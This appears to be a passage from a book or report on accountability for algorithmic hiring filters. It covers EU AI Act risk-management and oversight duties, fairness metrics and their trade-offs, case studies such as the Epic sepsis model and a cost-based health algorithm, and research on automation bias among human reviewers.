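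The vendor also needs a risk register, with an entry for the fault in how its system handles career breaks. If the vendor cannot remove the fault, the employer can add the risk to its own register and decide whether to accept it.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 9 of the AI Act legally requires the vendor, as the filter's provider, to manage the system's risks. The vendor must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and keep the analysis up to date throughout the system's life. It should design risks out where technically feasible, add controls for those it can't eliminate, and give deployers the information and training they need. It must also set measures and thresholds before testing the system, so that it can't adjust them to fit the results.

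Some risk will remain, and Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires that it "is judged to be acceptable", but doesn't specify who judges or by what standard. The Act's quality management rules require the provider to set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff, and a careful provider would name the person who makes this judgment there.

For hiring systems, the vendor also carries out the assessment before release. Among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body, according to the preamble to the 2026 amendments by the European Parliament and Council. A public authority can still inspect the vendor's file later.

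Article 27 separately requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess and price life and health insurance. A city council would have to complete the assessment before first using the hiring filter. The private employer in the hiring case would not, although EU data protection law may well require it to assess the risks to applicants' personal data.

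The council would have to describe how and how often it will use the filter, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee it, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It would then notify the authority of the results. Under the 2026 amendments, it can reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment, and the AI Office must produce a template questionnaire, including through an automated tool. These changes will save work, but they may make it easier to complete the assessment without thinking about the particular system.

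Article 72 requires the vendor to collect and analyse data on how the filter performs after release, following a written plan. The Commission no longer has to impose a binding template for the plan, but it must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. Steptoe points out that providers must still have a monitoring system and a plan. The vendor never sees the quarterly samples, so it will struggle to monitor wrongful rejections without the employer's help. The purchase contract should therefore require the employer to share its counts of these rejections.

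Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authorities as soon as it establishes a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

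Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The filter's 336 expected errors a year would not normally count, but a finding that it had unlawfully disadvantaged women returning from maternity leave probably would. The vendor would report this to the national authority. If the model company had built the filter on its own model and sold it, it would report to the AI Office instead.

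Many existing filters will be exempt from these duties at first, because the amended Act covers high-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

Responsibility for incidents remains unsettled in the United States too. NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants in May 2026, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the work still to do.

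### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treatment works best when it starts early. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that used patients' records to calculate their risk of sepsis. The model is one of the documented cases Agyei examines in *Beyond the algorithm*.

Epic had built the model from the records of about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and was supplying it to hundreds of hospitals, whose patients and working practices might differ from those at the original three. Both Epic and its customers therefore had reason to test the model, but there was little independent published evidence on how well it worked.

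In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, testing it on patients whose data had not been used to develop it. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's academic health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 per cent.

At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model identified 33 per cent of sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709. It still raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. Its ability to distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it scored 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents.

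The model also added little to what doctors already noticed. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, the group an early warning is supposed to help.

Epic replied that the study did not account for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. This is a fair point about a study at one health system, but it also shows a problem with dividing the work between vendor and hospital. Epic regarded local tuning as the hospital's job, while a hospital could easily assume that a product sold nationwide already worked. If each hospital's risk register had included missed sepsis cases, with an owner and a minimum sensitivity, someone there would have had to check whether the model met it.

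In October 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed how it defined the onset of sepsis and recommended that hospitals train the model on data from their own patients before clinical use. A federal rule of December 2023 required developers of certified health record software to give customers information about predictive tools, including how they had validated them. Two years later, the health department proposed dropping such disclosures. The 2021 figures describe the original model and cannot be used to judge its successor or newer sepsis tools.

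### When organisations grade themselves

The organisation assessing the risk usually wants to use the system, yet it writes the questions, sets the limit on acceptable risk and judges its own answers. Staff may also come to believe that completing a form is enough. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, discuss this "tick-box" criticism of ethics checklists. They use a checklist only to help people get started, leave it deliberately incomplete, and have groups argue over which problems are most serious. This approach is sensible, but an organisation in a hurry can complete the checklist without having that discussion.

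Canada has one of the longest records of assessing these risks in government. Since April 2020, federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a new automated system to make or support administrative decisions. The department answers a questionnaire, and the resulting score places the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as outside review and more human involvement. The department must also publish the results of the assessment.

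A single risk score can mislead. Under this scoring system, a department that earns at least 80 per cent of the points available for precautions has its raw risk score cut by 15 per cent. Because the reduction depends on total points, good record-keeping and consultation can help lower the score even if they do nothing about the most serious risk.

Compliance is also hard to judge. In 2024 a research group led by Joanna Redden at Western University in Ontario compiled a register of roughly 300 automated tools in Canadian government, while the federal portal held only about 20 assessments. The gap overstates noncompliance, because the rule does not cover older systems or tools that play no part in decisions about people. But outsiders could ask about the missing assessments only because departments had to publish them. There is much less evidence on whether the assessments made any system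 safer or fairer.

A score can also hide who bears the harm. In the hiring case, suppose a tenth of the rejected applicants, 840 people a year, have had a career break, and 16 per cent of them were rejected wrongly. The overall error rate is still 4 per cent, well within the limit, but the rate for everyone else is about 2.7 per cent. Rejected applicants with career breaks are therefore six times as likely as the others to have been rejected wrongly. The entry needs separate limits for groups at particular risk, and a larger sample of their applications.

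Harm to outsiders becomes harder to see as reports move up an organisation. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft for NIST, recommends combining technology risk registers into one enterprise-wide risk profile. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), this lets executives compare risks in financial, mission and reputational terms. It should get a serious technical risk onto the board's agenda. But wrongly rejecting a job applicant may cost the applicant a year's salary and the employer almost nothing, so it will be near the bottom of a list ranked by cost to the company. Recording the number of people harmed beside the cost would at least keep the harm visible.

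A self-assessment can be useful later even if it is not impartial. If an HR director accepted an error rate of up to 6 per cent and the samples showed 9 per cent for three quarters, a court can compare what she signed with what she did, without having to trust her judgement. An employer with no register can claim that it never expected the errors, and that claim is much harder to disprove.

This works only if the forum can obtain the register and the figures in it were recorded honestly. A private employer's register normally stays inside the company until an authority or court demands it. Deployers may avoid careful monitoring because they fear producing evidence against themselves, and the same fear gives managers a reason to write vague entries or set limits so high that nothing will ever breach them. Regulators and courts can weaken that incentive by treating a missing or meaningless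 entry as a failing in itself, and by being more lenient with a company that recorded a risk candidly and acted when the risk reached the limit.

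## Measuring unfair outcomes and finding where they arise

If a risk register sets separate limits for particular groups, someone has to compare how the system treats them. Fairness measures make that comparison possible and turn a general duty to be fair into something a named party must demonstrate for particular people. A court could not check an employer's promise of "no bias", but if the employer promises that women who could do the job will fail its hiring filter no more often than men who could, an authority can ask for the figures and the head of recruitment has to produce them.

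The same system can be fair by one measure and unfair by another, so an organisation can often find a measure that makes its system look fair. Someone should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results, and defend the choice.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths guideline

The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of a group that the system selects. Selection-rate parity means that this rate is equal across groups. The impact ratio shows how far a system is from parity by dividing one group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If 20 per cent of women and 25 per cent of men pass a test, the impact ratio for women is 0.80.

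Under guidelines dating from 1978 (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024), US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it involves few people. For example, if 9 of 50 women and 15 of 50 men pass, the ratio of their pass rates is 0.60, but a gap that size could easily be chance.

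Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticize programmers for turning this rule of thumb into a software metric and calling it "disparate impact", the name of a whole body of law. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find discrimination, and courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance. An employer can defend a practice as job-related and necessary, and the claimant can then point to an equally effective alternative that does less harm. EU law prohibits indirect discrimination but has no numerical threshold, as Galdón-Clavell notes in *Applied and Filtered* (2026).

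The American guideline may not last. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they ignore an employer's likely intent and push employers to hire by race. The EEOC then sent the White House a proposal to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, though the National Law Review reported that the agency had yet to issue one. Withdrawal would leave in place the disparate-impact test that Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991.

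### Equal error rates and the conflict between measures

Selection rates don't reflect whether applicants could do the job. Equal error rates take this into account by requiring that suitable applicants in each group have the same chance of being wrongly rejected, and that unsuitable applicants in each group have the same chance of passing. Another common criterion, predictive parity, requires that the same share of those who pass in each group are suitable.

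These demands conflict when groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of suitable applicants. Suppose a filter has equal error rates for two groups of 100:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants (base rate) | 50 | 20 |
| Suitable applicants who pass | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Unsuitable applicants who pass | 5 (10%) | 8 (10%) |
| Selection rate | 45% | 24% |
| Share of those passing who are suitable | 89% | 67% |

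The impact ratio for group B is 0.53, far below four-fifths. To equalise the selection rates, the filter would have to pass 21 more people from group B. At most four of them could be suitable, so it would pass at least 25 of the group's 80 unsuitable applicants (31 per cent), compared with 10 per cent in group A. To make people who pass equally likely to be suitable in both groups, while still passing 16 suitable people from group B, the filter could pass only two of that group's unsuitable applicants (2.5 per cent).

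No cleverer software can avoid this. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives it from an identity that holds for any yes-or-no classifier:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For the filter, p is the base rate, PPV is the share of applicants who pass that are suitable, FNR is the share of suitable applicants it rejects, and FPR is the share of unsuitable applicants it passes. If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups but p differs, FPR must differ too.

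Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. Their three conditions are that a given score implies the same likelihood of suitability in every group, that suitable people have the same average score in every group, and that unsuitable people do too. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. In the example, even a perfect filter would fail selection-rate parity, because it would pass 50 people from one group and 20 from the other. A lottery would achieve both selection-rate parity and equal error rates, but only because it ignores suitability.

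The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. The vendor replied that the label was about equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova shows that these findings can both be true because 51 per cent of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39 per cent of the white defendants. More data would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which errors matter.

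Error rates can also mislead. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that they depend on how risk is distributed within a group as well as on how accurate the predictions are, so a developer can sometimes equalise them by making worse predictions for one group. In its example, false positive rates became equal only once the risk scores for Black defendants were barely better than random, so which Black defendants the tool would detain depended mostly on chance rather than risk.

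For the hiring filter, the share of suitable applicants who are rejected is arguably the best measure for accountability, because those are the people the filter wrongs. The 4 per cent in the employer's risk register is a different figure, the share of rejected applicants who were suitable. But someone has to judge who was suitable, and if that person is biased, the share of suitable applicants rejected will look reassuringly low. Selection rates don't require this judgement, so they are better for flagging possible unfairness than for proving it.

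### What a pass mark can do

Suppose the vendor tested the filter only at a pass mark of 70. The employer later raises the mark to 75 because its recruiters have too many applications to read. Scoring the same 1,000 women and 1,000 men at each mark gives these results:

| Pass mark | Women who pass | Men who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (old) | 270 | 330 | 0.82 |
| 75 (new) | 180 | 300 | 0.60 |

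Nobody has altered the filter, and the vendor's report of 0.82 was accurate. But of the 120 applicants who met the old mark but not the new one, 90 were women. The employer's setting has created a disparity that the vendor's test did not show, and the head of recruitment has to explain it. It matters whether the higher mark finds better staff, because under the EEOC's guidelines an employer with two about equally valid procedures should use the one with less adverse impact.

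The U.S. Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral change by an employer is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, and cites a court that extended similar reasoning to sex. On that view, an employer would presumably be safer restoring the old mark because the new one serves no purpose than because the ratio fell.

The vendor also has results to explain. With 1,000 people in each group, the six-point gap at the old mark is almost three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the ratio meets the four-fifths threshold. The employer also did not cause so many women to score between 70 and 75. If the vendor had reported the ratio at every mark its customers can choose, it would have warned the employer before the employer changed the mark.

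Counting passes cannot show whether the training data contributed. The recruiters can learn more by extending their blind quarterly sample to applications above the pass mark. If, among the applicants they would interview, women score lower than men, the filter is underrating suitable women. The employer can then remove the career breaks from copies of real applications and score them again. If the scores rise, the filter penalises breaks, though the penalty might come from the model company's model rather than the hiring records. To find out, the vendor would have to retrain the filter on records in which people with breaks were hired as often as comparable people without them, and change nothing else. If the gap shrinks, the records contributed to it. Only the vendor can run this last test, so the employer's contract needs to require it.

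### Causal fairness

Those tests ask what would have happened if one thing had been different. Causal definitions of fairness make the same question precise. Kusner and colleagues proposed the best-known one, counterfactual fairness, in 2017. A decision about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had she belonged to another group, with everything that follows from group membership changed as well. In symbols, for every possible decision y and every other group a′:

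P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a)

Here a is the applicant's actual group, x is the rest of her application, and Ŷ(a′) is the decision she would have received as a member of group a′. To calculate Ŷ(a′), an analyst needs a structural causal model, which is a set of equations for how each fact about an applicant arises from others.

Changing "female" to "male" on an application doesn't fully test for sex bias, since as a man the applicant might never have taken a career break. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses a simpler test that resets an applicant's protected features to those of the privileged group, scores the application again, and flags it if the decision changes. The test takes little effort and gives an auditor a ranked list of cases to examine. But it would miss a filter whose only fault was penalising career breaks, unless the auditor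 included them among the protected features.

Zhang and Bareinboim showed in 2018 how to split a disparity between groups into direct, indirect and spurious parts. At the new pass mark, 30 per cent of men and 18 per cent of women pass, a gap of 12 percentage points. Suppose an analysis finds that one point is direct, because the filter marks down words such as "women's" in the name of a sports club. Seven points are indirect, because women take more career breaks and the filter penalises breaks. The other four are spurious. The employer advertised on a course that attracts mostly women, whose graduates have little work experience, and the filter rewards experience. The advertising, and not anything about being a woman, produced that part of the gap. (These parts add up neatly only in simple models. When causes interact, the split depends on which group the analyst takes as the starting point.)

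The split helps show who should answer. The vendor has to explain the sports clubs, and the employer has to explain its advertising. The indirect part is harder because it depends on whether a career break is a fair reason to reject someone for this job, and no equation can decide whether a reason is fair. Most people would accept an indirect path as legitimate if women failed more often because fewer held a licence the job legally requires.

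These methods also rest on strong assumptions. The analyst must draw the right causal diagram, include every important common cause, and choose equations that hold for hypothetical cases, such as this applicant if she were a man. Two models can fit the data equally well and still give different results for her. An organisation that chooses its own diagram can therefore influence the result, much as it can by choosing its own fairness measure.

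Some scholars object to treating race or sex as a causal variable. The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that something can be a cause only if someone could in principle change it. Defenders reply that experimenters can change how others perceive a person. Bertrand and Mullainathan did this in 2004 by sending employers fictitious CVs under different names. CVs with distinctively white names received about 50 per cent more replies than those with distinctively Black names. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann made a deeper objection in 2020, arguing that the features a model treats as effects of sex are part of what being a woman means in a given society, so no one can change sex separately and see how those features respond.

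Their objection seems strong against a model meant to compute what an applicant's life would have been as a man. It is much weaker against the test in which the employer removes a career break from a copy of her application, because that test changes only a line on a form. The employer can then report how many women and how many men the penalty affects.

### The cost-based health algorithm

A system can be accurate, and even satisfy a fairness measure, while predicting the wrong thing. The standard example, which is among the cases Agyei examines, is a commercial algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. In a 2019 *Science* paper, Obermeyer and colleagues studied it using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Unusually for outsiders, they had access to the algorithm's scores, its inputs,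 the quantity it predicted and data on the patients' later health.

Patients above the 97th percentile of risk automatically qualified for consideration for the programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions against 3.8 for white patients, or 26 per cent more, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. In a simulation that removed this difference, the Black share of patients above the threshold rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

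The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race, and was about equally accurate for both groups. But at the same level of illness, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less, partly because they had less access to it. The bias came from using cost as a convenient stand-in for need, so retraining the algorithm to predict cost more accurately would not have helped.

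The manufacturer confirmed the result in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It worked with the researchers and found that predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to the company's owner, UnitedHealth, the same month the study appeared. A 2024 federal rule required health providers and insurers that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in such tools. The original figures describe one product as it was a decade ago, so they are weak evidence about current products.

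The hiring vendor made a similar choice when it trained the filter on past hires. The filter predicts whom employers used to hire, not who would do the job well. If past managers avoided hiring people with career breaks, a test against the same records would count those decisions as correct.

### Disparities that averages hide

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence from a system in real use. The researchers obtained the records of pymetrics, a vendor that had applicants play online games and compared their play with that of an employer's current staff. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

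Overall, the vendor's models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which looks acceptable. But when the researchers examined each position separately, they found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6 per cent of positions, which received about 26 per cent of Black applicants' applications. The share of positions with an adverse impact was 17.6 per cent before a statistical correction for results due to chance. In an interview for Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026), Bana compared the pattern to a model that favours one group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced.

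The games contained no obvious information about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. This makes the finding more worrying, but it does not establish unlawful discrimination. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of who would have done the job well, about 60 per cent of applicants had not stated their race, and tools that read CVs may behave differently. Their recommendation to test each position separately still seems right, since an average across positions may not reflect outcomes for the job a person applied for. The sample calculation issued for New York City's bias-audit law appears to pool all the data instead.

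Gaps in outcomes can vary by stage of the hiring process as well as by job. Galdón-Clavell, who works for an auditing firm, examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies at Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff search a commercial platform and shortlist candidates. Women and men did about equally well overall, but in mid-salary shortlisting the ratio for women was 0.786, which is close enough to 0.80 to treat with caution. The data lacked candidates' qualifications, and the vendor did not disclose how its platform matched and ranked people, so nobody could tell how much of the gap came from the platform, the staff or the candidates' experience.

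An impact ratio is calculated only from the people in a system's records, so it cannot show who is missing from them. In the same audit, people aged 55 and over made up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force but did not appear in the records at all. Such a complete absence looks more like the result of a rule or a gap in the data than of a ranking method.

### Whether to use the system at all

Critics object that fairness measures encourage organisations to adjust systems they should abandon. Amnesty International, which helps campaigners investigate and end abusive government systems, calls fairness methods "a limited tool" in its *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit*. It warns that purely technical research can suggest that any problem has a technical fix, and can distract from the financial or political motives for building a system.

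The objection is valid within limits. A fraud detector may falsely accuse the same share of every group, but that does not help an innocent claimant who loses her benefits. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled against SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life. Calculating an impact ratio could not have resolved that complaint. Fairness measures also cannot establish that a test is worth using. If a game used to screen applicants does not predict job performance, the employer has no good reason to reject anyone based on it, even if it rejects the same share of every group.

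But without measurement, some harms would be invisible, including those at the American hospital and in Barcelona. Abandoning a system also means going back to whatever it replaced. When researchers sent fictitious applications to large American companies, they found discrimination against distinctively Black names in about 7 per cent of positions, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Some of those companies may have used algorithms too, so the result doesn't isolate human bias, but it suggests that an employer should measure bias in its recruiters' decisions as well as in its filter's.

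An employer can take the criticism seriously by settling the filter's purpose before anyone calculates a ratio. The HR director should ask whether the filter predicts good work, whether rejecting people this way is lawful and decent, and what the employer would do without it. She also needs the authority to refuse to use it. Otherwise the measurements will mostly help the vendor find a pass mark at which the ratio reaches 0.80.

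## Deciding what a human reviewer can answer for

In the hiring case, the recruiter is the last person who can stop a wrongful rejection. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80 per cent of organisations using AI hiring tools said in one survey that they do not reject applicants without human review. The recruiter's approval identifies her with each decision, but she can fairly be held answerable for a mistake only if she had a real chance of catching it.

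### Four conditions for a meaningful review

To answer for a decision, a reviewer needs the information, time, competence and authority to disagree with the system. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor, has a similar list and adds that the reviewer must actually intend to prevent harm. An employer can check each condition, although every measure has a weakness:

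| Condition | What to measure | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Information | How often the reviewer can find, on her usual screen, the fact that should change the result | An explanation of the score may persuade her without informing her |
| Time | Time per case, compared with an unhurried reading | She may leave a file open without reading it |
| Competence | Accuracy when the system is wrong, and when it is right | Someone who rejects all advice catches every error |
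| Authority | Override rate, and how many overrides managers reverse | Reviewers who expect trouble stop overriding, so managers have nothing to reverse |

A system's explanations do not necessarily help the reviewer. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When the software gave wrong recommendations with simple, readable explanations, the clinicians chose less accurately. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites another experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. A recruiter probably gains more from knowing the filter's faults, such as how it treats career breaks, than from reading a paragraph justifying each score.

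Reviewers can also have formal authority over a decision but little practical ability to use it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff who were supposed to check automated welfare debts had targets that rewarded volume, and many sent out the notices without a proper review.

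### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of this bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 and 45.5 per cent correctly. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so these results don't show how often radiologists miss a real product's errors.

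Training does not remove reviewers' tendency to accept wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, while those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 per cent. The trial was small and had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice.

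Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) report the experiment closest to the hiring case in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They gave 528 people in the United States four minutes to read five CVs and pick three candidates to interview. Four candidates, two white and two non-white, were similarly qualified, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. Without recommendations, participants showed no significant racial preference. When a simulated AI recommended only candidates of one race for well-paid jobs, about 90 per cent of participants' choices favoured that race. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them.

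The main candidates were about equally good, so a participant might reasonably have used the AI as a tie-breaker. The participants came from an online panel, and they picked the unsuitable candidate in 15 per cent of the rounds, so some were probably paying little attention. The researchers excluded those rounds. But the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, and they were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair (EU Policy Lab, 2025).

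Other research is more encouraging. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect advice in 9 per cent of trials and West Point cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters partly corrected a gender bias in AI recommendations. A fairness score was at most 0.699 for the recommendations alone and 0.791 after recruiters reviewed them, but 0.813 when recruiters searched by themselves.

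Better information can also help reviewers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 doctors in which half the AI's recommendations were wrong. Some doctors saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on the judgements of three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations, although the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

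The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by international experts, concludes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. An employer therefore can't assume its recruiters will perform like radiologists or cadets, and has to test them.

### The moral crumple zone

A person who fails at a supervisory task may take the blame for the whole system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation.

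One of Elish's cases is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car's software misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber's self-driving mode had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Yet within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charging the driver. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors never charged Uber.

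The driver and Uber were both at fault. Investigators found that she had been watching a television show on her phone. As the EDPS notes, they also found that Uber's design did too little to ensure that she kept watching the road.

Elish contrasts such cases with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not have known that the software had failed, and lawsuits and press reports blamed the manufacturer or its machine. This suggests that a reviewer with partial control is more likely to be blamed than one with none. The recruiter is in that position because she opens each file and her name is on the approval.

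Removing the recruiter would spare her the blame and still leave the head of recruitment, who set the pass mark, and the HR director, who signed for the expected errors, to answer for the system. Elish accepts that society cannot hold a machine to account in a way that serves justice. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, also deny that current AI can bear responsibility, and they argue that calling a system "autonomous" hides the choices of the people who trained and deployed it.

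What the employer would lose is someone who can notice, before the letter goes out, that the filter has misjudged this particular applicant. That is a good reason to keep a reviewer, provided she is able to notice. (How to divide the blame numerically between a person and a system is a separate problem, for causal models.)

### What the AI Act asks of each company

The vendor's duty appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The vendor must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build in the necessary measures itself or identify measures for the employer to take. Together these must enable overseers to:

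- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it;
- stop it safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a watchlist, the deployer generally may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, a requirement that does not apply to the recruiter.

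According to the text from the AI Act Service Desk, Article 26 requires the employer to give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but lets the employer organise its own resources to carry out the vendor's measures.

These duties cover information, competence and authority fairly well, but neither article mentions time, although a regulator could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to read a file. The articles also don't explicitly require anyone to show that overseers catch errors. A vendor might try to meet the duty on automation bias with a warning in the manual, which is far less preparation than the doctors in Pakistan had.

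### Whether oversight rules make things worse

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world and found two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. Second, the policies therefore make faulty systems look acceptable, because an agency can point to the human who checks the results, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. On this view, the recruiter's review could be worse than no review if the employer buys a filter it would have refused without one.

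Green proposes that an agency first justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. He does not want governments to ban algorithms altogether or to let them decide alone.

One reply is that oversight sometimes works, so the law should require proof in each case that it does. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* points to child welfare workers who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice, while accepting that oversight fails in many other uses. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the draft AI Act, argued that nobody should rely on oversight where tests show that it fails to prevent harm. The legal scholar Johann Laux, whose proposals the EDPS summarises, would instead build distrust of the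 overseers into the institution by having organisations rotate them, involve several people in decisions and publish the results of tests of their performance.

These replies are mostly compatible with Green's position, since he also asks for evidence that oversight works. The main disagreement is about who decides whether a system should be used at all. Public approval makes sense for a welfare agency, but a private employer has no obvious equivalent. Testing is easier to apply to hiring. It also directly addresses Green's worry about false security, because an employer that has measured its reviewers' failures can't honestly present those reviewers as a safeguard.

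### Forty seconds per file

Suppose the recruiter has 40 seconds for each rejected application and overrides one rejection in 200. The filter rejects 8,400 people a year, so she spends about 93 hours on the reviews and reverses 42 rejections. The employer's blind sample suggested that about 336 of the rejections are wrong. Even if all 42 overrides are correct, she catches only one error in eight.

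The override rate does not show this by itself. If only one in 200 of the filter's rejections were wrong, a recruiter with the same override rate could be catching every mistake. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases, which could mean that they deferred to it or that it was usually right. A high override rate does not prove independent judgement either. A recruiter who reversed one rejection in ten at random would look 20 times as independent, but she would rescue only about 34 of the 336 wrongly rejected applicants.

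The 40 seconds also don't prove that the review was careless. A careful review that fast is unlikely, since the colleagues who read the blind samples take ten minutes per application. But some files need only a glance, and an experienced recruiter may quickly find the few that deserve more.

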